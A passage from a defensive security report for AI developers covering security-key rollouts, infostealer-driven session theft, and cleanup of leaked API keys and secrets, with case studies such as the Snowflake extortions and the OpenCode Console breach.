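The differences in measured time were not statistically significant (p = .078), although the study's summary emphasizes the five seconds that fingerprints saved. The difference in opinion was much clearer, with employees giving the keys an average of 84 and the old method 60 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The employees were volunteers, and more than half were engineers, so a whole workforce might be less enthusiastic.

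The complaints were mostly practical. Ten employees worried about carrying the key between home and office, and one couldn't open the intranet after forgetting the key. Ten disliked having to choose a login method in an operating system pop-up every time. Eight had trouble with the fingerprint reader, and six were short of USB ports. Some employees who had switched to fingerprints forgot their PINs and needed help to get back in.

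The most common complaint, from twelve employees, was the number of separate logins. Many of the company's services were not connected to its single sign-on, which lets one login open several services, and these still required a password and a code. Six employees preferred the key but wanted to go back to the old method afterwards just to have one way of logging in.

Google's earlier experience was smoother. Lang and colleagues report that when Google moved more than 50,000 employees from one-time codes to keys, logins became markedly faster and the failure rate fell from 3 percent to zero. Most employees got a tiny key for each computer, about two per person, which stayed in the USB port. They still typed a password, so the key needed only a touch and no PIN. The German employees feared that a key left in the port would break in transit. A developer can avoid many of these complaints by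 giving each person two keys that fit the company's laptops, or by using the laptops' built-in fingerprint readers.

### Training as a substitute

Firms often buy phishing training instead, or rely on what they already have. Cloudflare trains all employees to report suspicious messages, yet three typed in their passwords, up to 4 percent of those who received the phishing texts. At 4 percent, an attacker who texted 1,000 people would collect about 40 passwords. Training that halved the rate would still leave 20, and the attacker may need only one.

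Training did help Cloudflare respond quickly. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, and two minutes after the first reports the security team had confirmed that company devices could no longer open the fake site. The site was offline within 40 minutes. Cloudflare did not punish the three employees, which probably makes the next victim more willing to report. A developer should keep training people to report these messages, but not count on training to stop them from being fooled. Twilio ordered more training after its breach but also gave every employee a FIDO2 key.

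### The order of a rollout

1. **Administrators.** They come first because a stolen administrator's login can change everyone else's. They are also few and technically skilled, so they can find the problems before the rest of the company meets them. Each needs two hardware keys, one of them kept somewhere safe.
2. **All staff.** The developer should connect as many services as it can to single sign-on before handing out keys, or employees will have to juggle old and new methods as they did in Germany. They also need to know what the keys are for. Eight of the employees that Lassak and colleagues questioned did not believe that keys resist phishing, and only six did.
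3. **Contractors.** They often use their own computers and may come and go without the IT department hearing of it. A contractor who can't use a key should not have access to internal systems.
4. **Removal of weaker methods.** The developer switches off text codes, app codes and push prompts for each group once that group has working keys. Until then the keys are a convenience, and an attacker can still ask for a code.
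5. **Account recovery.** The rules for lost keys have to exist from the first day. The developer tightens them in this last step, when a recovery request becomes the easiest way left to get in.

Google's published support figures cover mid-2014 to late 2015. The vast majority of its employees had switched by the end of that period, but Google did not require keys from everyone until early 2017. Support requests per person rose slightly during the rollout and then fell, and at every stage codes caused more of them than keys did. Developers with a few hundred or a few thousand employees should be able to finish much sooner because browsers and operating systems now support FIDO2, though old software will slow some of them down.

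### How attackers get around the keys

*Fallbacks.* People don't always have their security keys with them. In Google's 2018 data, users with two-factor login passed 67 percent of requests for a security key, compared with 82 percent for text codes. Those who tried the key almost always succeeded, so the rest had skipped the request or given up. If a login page offers a text code to anyone who clicks "try another way", an attacker can choose that option too. Google did not let anyone who failed a check then choose a weaker kind. In the German study, 71 of the 355 logins recorded during the weeks with keys still used a password and code, mainly because some people switched late.

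An attacker can phone the help desk, claim to be an employee who has lost a key, and ask for a reset. If the help desk agrees, the attacker registers a new key and can log in as that employee. Help desks usually check callers by asking them questions, but Google's data suggest that this is nearly worthless because phishers often know the answers. When phishers answered the question about the account's phone number, they were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for genuine owners recovering their accounts.

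Before resetting a login, a help desk should check something that a caller can't learn from a phishing page or a stolen database. The employee's second key is the best proof. Without it, the employee can come to the office, or a manager who knows them can confirm their identity on a video call that the manager starts. The help desk should also notify the employee through every known channel, and resets for administrators should require two people. An honest employee will sometimes lose half a day to these checks, which is a good reason to hand out spare keys.

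*Forgotten accounts.* Companies rarely have a complete list of their logins. The company in the German study could not connect its VPN, which staff used to reach the network from outside, to its new login system. Its intranet required only a password. Test accounts, shared mailboxes and accounts of people who have left are easy to miss. Twilio's attackers texted former employees as well as current ones. A former employee's account that still works is useful to an attacker because its owner won't notice anything odd.

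A small remainder of such accounts matters a great deal. Suppose 30 employees submit their details to a relaying fake site, which at Cloudflare's rate would take messages to about 760 people. If every account accepts relayed codes, all 30 are exposed. If only a fraction *f* of accounts still accept them, spread evenly among staff, then:

expected number exposed = 30 × *f*

chance that at least one is exposed = 1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

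With *f* at 2 percent, the expected number is 0.6, a fiftieth of what it was. But the chance that the attacker gets at least one account is still about 45 percent. To bring it below 5 percent, no more than about one account in 600 could still accept a code. The assumption of an even spread may be too optimistic, because the people who get exceptions are often executives, or engineers with old tools and wide access.

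The developer can check its progress by using the login system's records to count the accounts that could still log in with a code or a password alone. The number of employees who have received keys is a poor measure, because an attacker may still be able to get into their accounts without one. The developer should also list the services that don't use the central login, since those records won't cover them. To find out whether the rules hold in practice, it can have one tester try to log in without a key and another phone the help desk claiming to have lost one.

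## Stopping infostealers and stolen sessions

A security key does not protect the session token that a website issues after login. The browser usually stores the token in a small file called a cookie and sends it with every later request. Until the token expires, the website treats anyone who presents it as the employee, without asking for the password or the key.

A fake page that relays a login to the real site can capture the session token, but a FIDO2 key prevents this. The main remaining danger is malware on the employee's own computer, especially infostealers.

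### How a stolen session reaches its buyer

Victims often install the malware themselves. According to Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure*, criminals hide infostealers in cracked software, meaning paid programs with the copy protection removed, and promote it through hijacked Google Ads and Facebook accounts. Okta traced one infection in Israel to a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. Criminals also use web pages that pretend to check whether the visitor is human or to fix a fault. The page copies a command to the clipboard and tells the visitor to open a system window and paste it in. The command downloads and runs the malware.

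Infostealers also infect Macs. At least 15 percent of the infections that Flare attributed to AMOS, a Mac infostealer, exposed a corporate login, compared with about 10 percent for the most common infostealer families. Flare suspects this is because Macs are more common in companies than among gamers.

The malware runs with the employee's permissions, so it can read the files where browsers keep passwords and cookies. Google tried to prevent this in 2024 by having Chrome encrypt sensitive data so that other programs could not easily decrypt it, but Okta reports that malware developers quickly found workarounds. Okta also examined 44,791 tokens of one common type and found readable names, phone numbers or email addresses in 17.7 percent of them. These details could help a criminal who phones a help desk.

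The malware sends the criminals everything it collects from one computer as a single bundle, called a log. Dealers distribute logs on the messaging service Telegram and on criminal marketplaces, and give some away to attract customers to weekly or monthly subscriptions. Buyers have tools that search the logs for a particular company's login page or extract only the session tokens for AI services.

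Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found vendors who also sell "checkers", programs that test whether a stolen token still works. He found AI access on sale at 70 to 90 percent below standard subscription prices, though some of these sellers exploit free trials instead of hijacking accounts. One software architect was billed $25,000 for usage he had not authorized, and one organization's bill reached nearly $1 million.

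To use a token, the buyer loads it into an "anti-detect" browser, which is built to use stolen login data without triggering security checks. The buyer can also connect through a proxy (a relay server) near the victim's home to avoid "impossible travel" alarms, which go off when one account appears in two distant places within a short time.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) describes TRIPLESTRENGTH, Google's name for a group that took over companies' cloud accounts with stolen passwords and cookies, some from infostealer logs. The group used the victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency.

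### What the samples of stolen data show

Okta analysed a free batch of logs that appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026, and came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It counted the session tokens for well-known services and checked how many had passed their expiry date.

| Provider | Distinct tokens | Not yet expired | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
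| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 |
| Cursor, an AI coding tool | 32 | 16 (50%) | 26 |

OpenAI is missing from the table because most of its tokens were encrypted, and Okta counted those separately. Okta found 2,937 encrypted tokens, mostly OpenAI's. An attacker can't read them but may still be able to replay them.

The unexpired counts are upper limits on the number of working tokens, because a service can cancel a token before it expires. The differences between providers probably reflect how long each lets a session last. The counts also mix personal accounts with business ones. Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens is true only if every Google login counts, since one login covers all of Google's services. Dealers may also give away logs they have already picked over, in which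 case paid logs would be fresher. Okta sells a service that detects stolen sessions, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

Flare's sample is about 3,000 times larger, with 18.7 million logs from infections between January and November 2025. Flare searched them for logins to the central services that give access to a company's other systems, such as Microsoft Entra ID and Okta, and found them in 2.05 million logs, or 11 percent. Of these logs, 1.17 million also contained a session cookie for such a service. The monthly share of logs with these logins rose from about 6 percent in January 2024 to nearly 14 percent in November 2025.

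Flare could not tell how many of the credentials still worked or how many logs were duplicates. It identified corporate passwords fairly reliably from the web addresses saved with them, but it considers its cookie counts only a rough guide because cookies lack such markers. It left out Google Workspace, Google's service for companies, to avoid counting personal accounts, so its figures don't cover developers that use Google for staff logins.

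Flare thinks the share may be rising because more companies are adopting central logins, in which case the increase doesn't show that criminals have become better at reaching companies. Flare reports that exposed corporate logins rose 8 percent from 2024 to 2025 while total logs fell 20 percent, but it apparently compares a full year with eleven months. Per month, the rise is about 18 percent and the fall about 14 percent. Flare's forecast that one infection in five could expose a corporate login by the third quarter of 2026 is weakly supported because it relies on preliminary figures for the first 17 days of December 2025.

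Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026, or about 230 credentials per device. Its monthly device count is lower than Flare's for 2025, but the two companies collect from different sources, so the difference doesn't show that infections are falling.

SOCRadar's report of stolen Claude sessions, *Anthropic Links Claude Session Theft to Infostealer Malware* (August 31, 2026), is much narrower. It relies on a warning from Anthropic that one user posted on Reddit. The user traced the infection to a cracked game. The malware had taken passwords, cookies and session data from Chrome, and the attacker did not need to pass another two-factor check. The attempt to misuse the Claude account failed. Anthropic signed the user out, which cancelled the stolen session, and warned that malware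 still on the computer could steal the next one.

A single case doesn't show how many people lost Claude sessions, and this one was not a breach of Anthropic's systems. Okta's finding of Claude tokens on about one in fifteen infected machines is better evidence of scale. Thieves can steal the sessions an AI developer's employees have with outside services, and those its customers have with its own models. The developer decides how long the customer sessions last and how its service checks them.

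The large number of stolen logins on sale doesn't translate directly into intrusions. Attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 10 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2023, 16 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025.

### The thefts from Snowflake customers

The best-documented attack with infostealer logs is the 2024 theft of data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse where companies store and search very large sets of records. The thieves, whom Mandiant tracks as UNC5537, obtained logs containing usernames and passwords for customers' Snowflake accounts. They logged in, downloaded the data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid.

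The oldest password came from an infection in November 2020 and still worked in 2024. In several cases the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software. Mandiant concluded that the campaign was "not the result of any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure".

The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026) lists three gaps in the accounts the thieves entered:

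- They had multi-factor login switched off, so a username and password were enough.
- Nobody had changed the stolen passwords, in some cases for as long as four years.
- They had no network allow list, a setting that accepts connections only from approved internet addresses.

Multi-factor login was the most important missing control. Even a one-time code would probably have stopped the thieves, as it stops most attackers who have only a leaked password. Regular password changes would have disabled old stolen passwords but not those stolen the week before. An allow list of network addresses would have blocked a thief connecting from elsewhere with either a password or a session token. At least 79.7 percent of the accounts the thieves used had already had credentials exposed, a warning the victims missed. A company that searched criminal markets for its own logins and reset the ones it found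 might have secured many of these accounts in time.

Prosecutors say the thefts ran from February to October 2024. In April, Mandiant obtained stolen records that it later traced to a customer's Snowflake account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (2026). Mandiant found more victims and contacted Snowflake in May. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Snowflake learned of the activity on May 23 and disclosed it a week later. Mandiant and Snowflake then notified about 165 organizations that they might be exposed. Prosecutors now say the thieves entered the accounts of that many customers, although the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* gives both "over 165" and "over 150".

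The known victims include Ticketmaster, LendingTree, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026). The thieves also took AT&T's call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers, covering six months of 2022. They collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the victim companies lost more than $9.5 million, not counting losses to the at least 100 million people whose records were exposed.

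Connor Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty on August 5, 2026. Cameron Wagenius, a former US soldier, received a 70-month sentence for his role in the AT&T and Snowflake data thefts (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*).

Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems, but Snowflake had let its customers rely on passwords alone. Snowflake has required a second factor by default for people using accounts created since October 2024. The Hacker News checked Snowflake's documentation in August 2026 and found that the last stage of the change, which blocks password-only login for the remaining users, would reach accounts one at a time between August and October. Trial accounts and "reader" accounts are exempt. A developer that stores data in Snowflake should therefore check whether the change has reached its own account.

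The Snowflake attackers used stolen passwords, so the case supports login controls more directly than session controls. There is less public evidence that criminals replay stolen sessions against companies, and these studies don't measure how many thefts most of the defences below prevent.

### Keeping infostealers off the computers that hold work sessions

A developer can start by allowing logins only from managed devices, meaning computers that it sets up, updates and can lock remotely. When the IT department prepares a laptop, it installs a certificate whose private key stays in the laptop's security chip. The login service checks that each computer holds such a key and rejects any that doesn't. An employee therefore can't log in from a home computer, even with the right security key, so malware there has no work session to steal.

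A device check at login doesn't protect a token copied from a managed laptop afterwards, unless the service also checks the device on later requests. Chrome may also copy saved work passwords to an employee's home computer if the employee signs in to Chrome with a personal account on a work laptop. Mandiant recommends that companies forbid this syncing and check for it.

Software allowlisting would stop a cracked game from starting on a managed computer. The company approves programs by their publisher's digital signature or by a fingerprint of the exact file. Mandiant also suggests an internal app store where employees can safely get the software they need.

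Allowlisting has gaps that infostealers can use. A pasted command may run through a tool built into the operating system, so the company also has to restrict those tools on computers whose users don't need them. Mandiant describes malware that gets a legitimate program to load a malicious library file, which would get past an allowlist that checks only the main program. Browser extensions need their own allowlist.

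Allowlisting is probably hardest to apply to an AI developer's engineers, who write and run new programs all day. A practical compromise is to have them run new code on remote machines that hold no browser sessions, and to keep a strict allowlist on the laptops they use for mail and internal sites. If some engineers must run unapproved code locally, the developer can give them login sessions that expire quickly and monitor them more closely.

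Endpoint detection catches some of what gets past the list. For example, it can raise an alarm when an unfamiliar program opens the files where a browser keeps its cookies. Infostealers may try to switch it off or hide from it, and because they need to run only once, an alarm ten minutes later comes too late to protect the data. The alarm can still give the security team time to cancel the sessions before a buyer uses them, provided that somebody responds at night and at weekends. Marsh McLennan found that wider coverage went with fewer breaches, which gives some support for putting the software on every computer, though the finding was not specific to infostealers.

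#### Personal computers used for work

Most of these controls fail on personal computers, because the company can't see what else runs on them. Family members may install games, and nobody enforces updates. Flare's *Infostealers Doesn't Discriminate* claims that 72 percent of infections pose a risk to an organization even when they look personal. Flare sells protection against this risk, and the figure gives little indication of how serious the risk is in each case.

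Contractors deserve particular attention. One contractor may work for several companies on the same laptop, so a single infection can give criminals access to all of them. A developer can deal with this in one of three ways:

- It can give contractors company laptops and refuse logins from anything else. This is the most reliable option.
- It can let them work through a remote desktop, where the browser and its sessions run on the company's server and the contractor's computer shows only a picture. Malware may still record the screen or the keyboard, but it finds no tokens for internal services to copy.
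- It can require its own security software on the contractor's computer, as Mandiant suggests for personal devices. The contractor may reasonably object, and the company still won't control what else runs on the machine.

### Making a stolen token useless

A developer should assume that some infections will succeed and limit what a copied token is worth. The simplest way is to shorten its life. Suppose malware copies a token at a random moment in its life, nobody notices, and the thief first uses it some time later. If *L* is the token's full lifetime and *d* is the delay before use:

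chance that the token still works = 1 − *d*/*L* if *d* is less than *L*, otherwise 0

With a delay of two days, a token valid for 30 days still works 93 percent of the time (28 ÷ 30), and on average the thief then has another 14 days to use it. A token valid for 12 hours is always dead. A token bound to the device is also useless, because the thief's computer can't prove that it is the employee's laptop. With the shorter delay of one hour, the picture changes:

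| Token | Chance it works after two days | Chance it works after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for 30 days | 93% | 99.9% |
| Valid for 12 hours | 0% | 92% |
| Bound to the device, with a cookie renewed every 10 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Short sessions work against thieves who buy logs days later but do little against those who collect tokens and use them at once. They also don't help if the malware is still running and sends the thief a new token after each login. The session lifetime has to be a fixed limit, because some services extend a session each time someone uses it, which lets a thief keep it open indefinitely.

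A developer should also check which token's lifetime it is shortening. Okta explains that many services issue access tokens that last from a few minutes to an hour, along with a refresh token that lasts much longer and is used to get new access tokens. An infostealer can take both, and a thief with a 90-day refresh token can keep getting new access tokens for 90 days.

A 12-hour session limit means roughly one login each working day. In Lassak and colleagues' study, employees needed about 20 seconds to log in with a key and PIN. At that speed, each person would spend about 75 minutes a year logging in, as long as one login opens every service. If each service asks separately, the total is several times higher and people will start looking for ways around the limit.

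#### How a token can be tied to one computer

Device-Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a browser technology from Google, ties a session to one computer in these steps:

1. After the employee logs in, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays in the computer's security chip, which will use it but not reveal it.
2. The browser sends the public key to the website, which records it with the session.
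3. The website issues a cookie that works for only a few minutes.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, the website sends a challenge, and the chip signs it with the private key.
5. The website checks the signature against the recorded public key and issues the next cookie.

The employee notices nothing because no step requires a touch or a PIN. A thief can copy the current cookie and use it elsewhere until it expires, but can't renew it. The technique doesn't remove the malware, so an attacker who controls the laptop can still send requests through the employee's browser, and the chip will keep signing them. That requires live control of one particular computer, which is much more work than buying a log.

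Adoption is at an early stage. Okta notes that each website has to add support on its own servers, and that the browsers that can use the technology include Chrome 145 for Windows, which it dates to March 2026. A developer can't bind sessions at a supplier that hasn't added support, but it can ask for it when the contract comes up for renewal. It can also add support to its own internal tools and its customers' login pages. Browsers without support usually fall back to ordinary cookies, so those sessions should be short.

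For programs that use access tokens outside a browser, Okta recommends a related method called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession. The program signs its requests with a private key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. The protection depends on how that key is stored, because malware that can copy a token from a file can probably copy a key from a file too.

#### Network limits and fresh logins

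While suppliers catch up, a network allow list can provide much of the same protection. The developer sends staff traffic through its own gateway and tells each supplier to accept only the gateway's addresses. A stolen token then fails from the buyer's computer, even through a proxy near the employee's home. Only some services offer this setting, sometimes only on their more expensive plans, and the company must also protect the gateway.

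A developer can also require a fresh login with the security key before sensitive actions, even within a valid session. Adding a new login device should be the first action covered, because a thief with a two-hour session could otherwise register their own key and return whenever they liked. The check also suits creating an API key, changing recovery details, exporting large amounts of data and approving someone else's access. If ordinary work triggers the request all day, employees will touch the key without reading the screen, which makes the check easier to abuse from an infected laptop.

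### Cancelling sessions as well as passwords

Companies that discover an infection often reset the employee's password first. This may leave the thief logged in, because some services don't end existing sessions when a password changes. SOCRadar's advice for affected users suggests a safer order:

1. Take the infected computer off the network.
2. From a clean device, end all the employee's sessions, at each service as well as at the central login.
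3. Change the passwords and replace every key or token that was on the computer.
4. Look through the records of each service for activity since the infection, beginning with new login devices and new connected apps.
5. Wipe the computer before the employee logs in on it again.

Ending the central session is not enough by itself, because mail, code storage and other services may each have issued their own tokens. Okta sells a feature that signs a user out of many services at once, but it works only with services that support it. A server can check a JSON web token, a common type, by its signature without consulting a central list. If the server relies on the signature alone, it will accept a stolen token until it expires, no matter what the administrator has cancelled, so these tokens should last only minutes.

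A developer can test these controls with one laptop and a test account. A tester logs in, copies the session cookies and loads them into a browser on another computer outside the company's network. If a service opens, a criminal who bought stolen cookies could open it too. The tester tries again after 12 hours, and again after the security team follows its normal procedure for an infected computer, and records how long each service takes to reject the copied session. Testing every important service takes a few days and shows which suppliers need shorter session limits, an allow list or replacing.

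## Removing long-lived keys and secrets

Programs also log in, and the controls on staff logins do not cover them. A training job logs in to fetch data from storage, a build system to publish new code, and a monitoring tool to read a database. Each usually proves its identity with a secret, a string of characters kept in a file or in memory.

Some programs use an API key, while others use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and often has its own password or key file. A cloud access key can let a program control servers and storage at a cloud provider.

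Automated logins that use long-lived secrets have no second factor, because nobody is there to touch a security key when a backup runs overnight. The service therefore accepts anyone who has a copy of the secret, often until someone remembers to revoke it.

In October 2026, an intruder used such credentials against Chainstack, which runs servers for blockchain users. According to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026), the intruder entered a test system through a dashboard that was open to the internet and still had its default administrator password. The intruder then obtained machine credentials that also worked on the live systems, and reached the live systems three days after the first break-in. The breach exposed customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled passwords). Security keys for every employee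 would not have stopped the move from the test system to the live one.

### How often secrets leak and how long they work

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Its software looks for known key formats and uses a machine-learning model to judge strings that have no fixed format. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Commits rose by 43 percent, so the increase came mainly from people publishing more code.

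GitGuardian also retested the secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 percent in January 2026. At that pace, half of the remaining ones would still work nearly eight years later. These figures cover only secrets that software can test automatically. Public GitHub also holds many hobby projects whose owners may not care, so companies with security staff probably do better.

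Secrets are more common in places that outsiders are not supposed to see:

| Where GitGuardian looked | Share with at least one secret |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub repositories (code collections) | 5.6% |
| Repositories on companies' own GitLab servers, left open by mistake | 12% |
| Docker images (packaged programs) in registries left open by mistake | 18% |
| Internal repositories | 32.2% |

GitGuardian thinks developers take less care with private code than with public code. Another likely reason is that public GitHub contains many small projects that never connect to anything. Either way, an intruder who gets into one engineer's account has a good chance of finding more logins there. In 28 percent of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside companies, the secret appeared only in chat, tickets or shared documents, where people paste keys while fixing something urgent. GitGuardian rated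 56.7 percent of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7 percent of those found only in code.

The best evidence on AI companies comes from the cloud security firm Wiz, which examined the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. Its *Exposure Report* found that 65 percent of those with a GitHub presence had leaked secrets that Wiz could verify. Wiz searched further than ordinary scanners do, checking old versions of code, deleted copies, build logs and employees' personal accounts. One company with no public repositories still leaked secrets through its 14 members.

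In the 65 percent figure, a company with one minor leak counts the same as a company with fifty serious ones, and Wiz sells security products. The individual cases Wiz found are more worrying. At one unnamed company, a token in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed the training data for many private models. A thief with such a token could bypass the approval rules for staff who handle weights. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to affected companies never arrived or got no reply.

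### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code. Its online service, Console, can store a team's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so that team members can use the models without seeing the keys. On October 17, 2026, OpenCode announced that intruders had broken in the night before. It told affected customers that the intruders had reached an old system it was shutting down, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

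| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by OpenCode | The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all with outside providers linked. Their saved keys may have been exposed. The coding agent itself was not affected. |
| Reported by users | Charges of about $450, more than $700 and $1,700 that they had not authorized |
| Disputed | OpenCode's description of the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack" |
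| Not disclosed | How the intruders got in, how the old system stored the keys, how many accounts the 1.4% represents |

Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* reported the charges based on what users said. Their claims are credible because OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to refund credits spent during the attack. The total is unknown. OpenCode's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure covers the whole product, so 1.4 percent of it would not be a meaningful number for Console.

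Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and it takes a great many answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) explains that stolen keys could help people in countries without access to American models collect those answers. OpenCode has not shown that anyone used these keys that way. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who objected to calling the theft of API keys distillation. The distinction matters to AI developers, who would lose far more from a rival's copied model than from refunding customers for charges on stolen keys.

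Anthropic and Google disabled the keys they believed the intruders had taken. Customers had to cancel the others themselves at each provider, because deleting a key from Console does not disable it at the provider.

Console's design kept keys off team members' laptops, which is good practice, but it also gathered many companies' keys in one place. Braintrust, which helps customers evaluate AI systems, had the same problem in May 2026, when it told every customer to replace their AI keys after an intruder got into a cloud account that held them, according to Secure Blink's *Braintrust Confirms AWS Cloud Breach, Issues Emergency API Key Rotation Alert*. A developer that moves its secrets to a central store should protect that store as carefully as its administrator accounts. It should also wipe the secrets from the old system on the day the new one takes over, even if the old system is due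 to shut down later.

### The order of the work

The developer begins with an inventory of its keys that records who owns each one, what it gives access to and which programs use it. Cloud providers and code hosts can list the keys they have issued, often with the date of last use. Keys that no program has used for several months are usually the easiest to remove.

Next, the developer scans for secrets that the inventory missed in private code and its full history, build logs, packaged programs, chat and tickets. Wiz's results are a reason to include employees' public accounts. A second scan on each engineer's computer can stop new secrets before they reach shared code. Scanners often test whether a secret still works, but what the secret opens is a better guide to urgency. GitGuardian found that fixing only the secrets confirmed to work would miss 46 percent of those it rated critical, because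 no tool could test them. It also judged about a tenth of working secrets to be nearly harmless, such as keys to test systems.

When the scan finds a leaked secret, the developer cancels it before deleting it from the file, because someone may already have copied it. GitGuardian found leaked credentials that still worked after companies had closed the open registries that exposed them. After cancelling the key, the team searches the service's records for any use of it since the leak. It should also try the old key until the service rejects it. Rankiteo's *OpenAI Codex Authentication Tokens Stolen in codexui-android npm Supply Chain Attack* gives a second-hand account of research in which deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes.

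Cancelling a key immediately can take down a product that depends on it. Safeguard, a software security firm that advised OpenCode's users, recommended creating the new key first, moving every program to it and then cancelling the old one. This order is reasonable when a key might have leaked. But if a thief is already using the key, or if it gives access to customer data or model weights, an hour's outage will usually do less harm than leaving the key active. The developer should decide in advance who can order that outage at night.

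#### Logins that expire by themselves

The lasting fix is to stop storing secrets. GitGuardian recommends identities that a platform issues to a program while it runs, and names SPIFFE, an open standard for them. In a typical arrangement:

1. A job starts, and the platform running it gives it a signed statement of which job it is.
2. The job presents the statement to the service it wants to use.
3. The service checks the platform's signature and looks up what that job may do.
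4. The service issues a credential that works for perhaps an hour, with only those permissions.

A short-lived credential is useless to a thief who finds it in an old log or a copied file after it has expired. But an attacker who runs code inside the job can do whatever the job can do, so the job's permissions need to be narrow. The service's rules also need to name the exact job, because a rule that accepts any job from a repository may accept one that an outsider submitted.

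Build systems are a good place to start removing long-lived keys. GitGuardian analysed what Shai-Hulud 2, malware hidden in open-source packages, had collected from 6,943 infected machines, 59 percent of which were shared build machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked.

#### Narrow scopes and spending caps

Some suppliers accept only ordinary API keys. The developer keeps these keys in a central vault and gives each project its own key with only the permissions that project needs. At the unnamed company Wiz described, a token limited to one project would have given access to a few models instead of 1,000. Test systems should never hold keys to live systems.

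A key that costs money to use also needs a limit:

largest loss = the smaller of (spending cap) and (thief's hourly spending × hours until someone cancels the key)

A thief who spends $200 an hour from midnight until eight in the morning runs up $1,600, which is close to the highest charge that OpenCode's users reported. A daily cap of $300 would limit the loss to $300. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* describes a member of an online forum who was sharing a stolen OpenAI account with a $150,000 limit in 2023. Seemant Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock, quoted by Global Security Mag (2026), recommends both caps and regular replacement of keys. In the OpenCode case a cap would have mattered more, because the charges appeared within hours and a 90-day replacement schedule would rarely have come due in time. However, a thief who uses up the allowance also shuts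 out the product's real users. An alert at half the cap gives the team time to react.

An AI developer also issues keys to its own customers. GitHub blocks commits that contain some well-known key formats, but it misses new ones. GitGuardian gives the example of 113,000 DeepSeek keys that leaked in 2025. The developer should give its key format to GitHub and the scanning companies before it issues any keys to customers.

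#### Decoy keys

A decoy key is a honeypot that looks like a genuine secret but has no useful permissions. The developer places decoys where a thief would search, such as a private repository, an old chat channel or the settings folder on an engineer's laptop. Any attempt to use one raises an alarm, and the team can use the decoy's location to identify which place the thief has reached.

Suppose a thief copies ten keys from a repository, one of them a decoy that triggers an alarm when used, and tries them in random order. The chance of an alarm is 10 percent after one attempt and 50 percent after five. Automated malware that tests every key will always trigger the alarm. A careful thief may recognise a decoy, especially when the key's format reveals which cloud account it belongs to and that account is known for decoys. The case for decoys is based more on how they work than on breach data,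 but they take little time to set up and produce few false alarms.

### How the clean-up goes wrong

Many teams try once to replace an important key, break something and give up. For example, an engineer might change a database password, find that a forgotten billing job failed that night, and restore the old password. GitGuardian describes keys copied into build settings, several repositories and packaged programs, which leads teams to choose to do nothing. In the Shai-Hulud data, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

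The developer can replace a key without breaking the programs that use it by letting the old and new keys both work for a while. It moves programs to the new key and monitors the old key's usage logs until nothing uses it, including jobs that run only at the end of the month. It then disables the old key without deleting it, so an engineer can restore it within minutes if something fails.

Some secrets are hard to replace, such as the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps so that customers' computers can recognise them as genuine. In March 2026 one of OpenAI's automated build jobs ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library, and that job had access to the certificate for its Mac apps. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate,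 but replaced it anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update. In May, malware in another library, TanStack, reached two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* says the incident affected its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI had to sign every app again and gave Mac users a second deadline, June 12. Keeping such keys on a separate machine that runs no outside code would reduce the need for these replacements.

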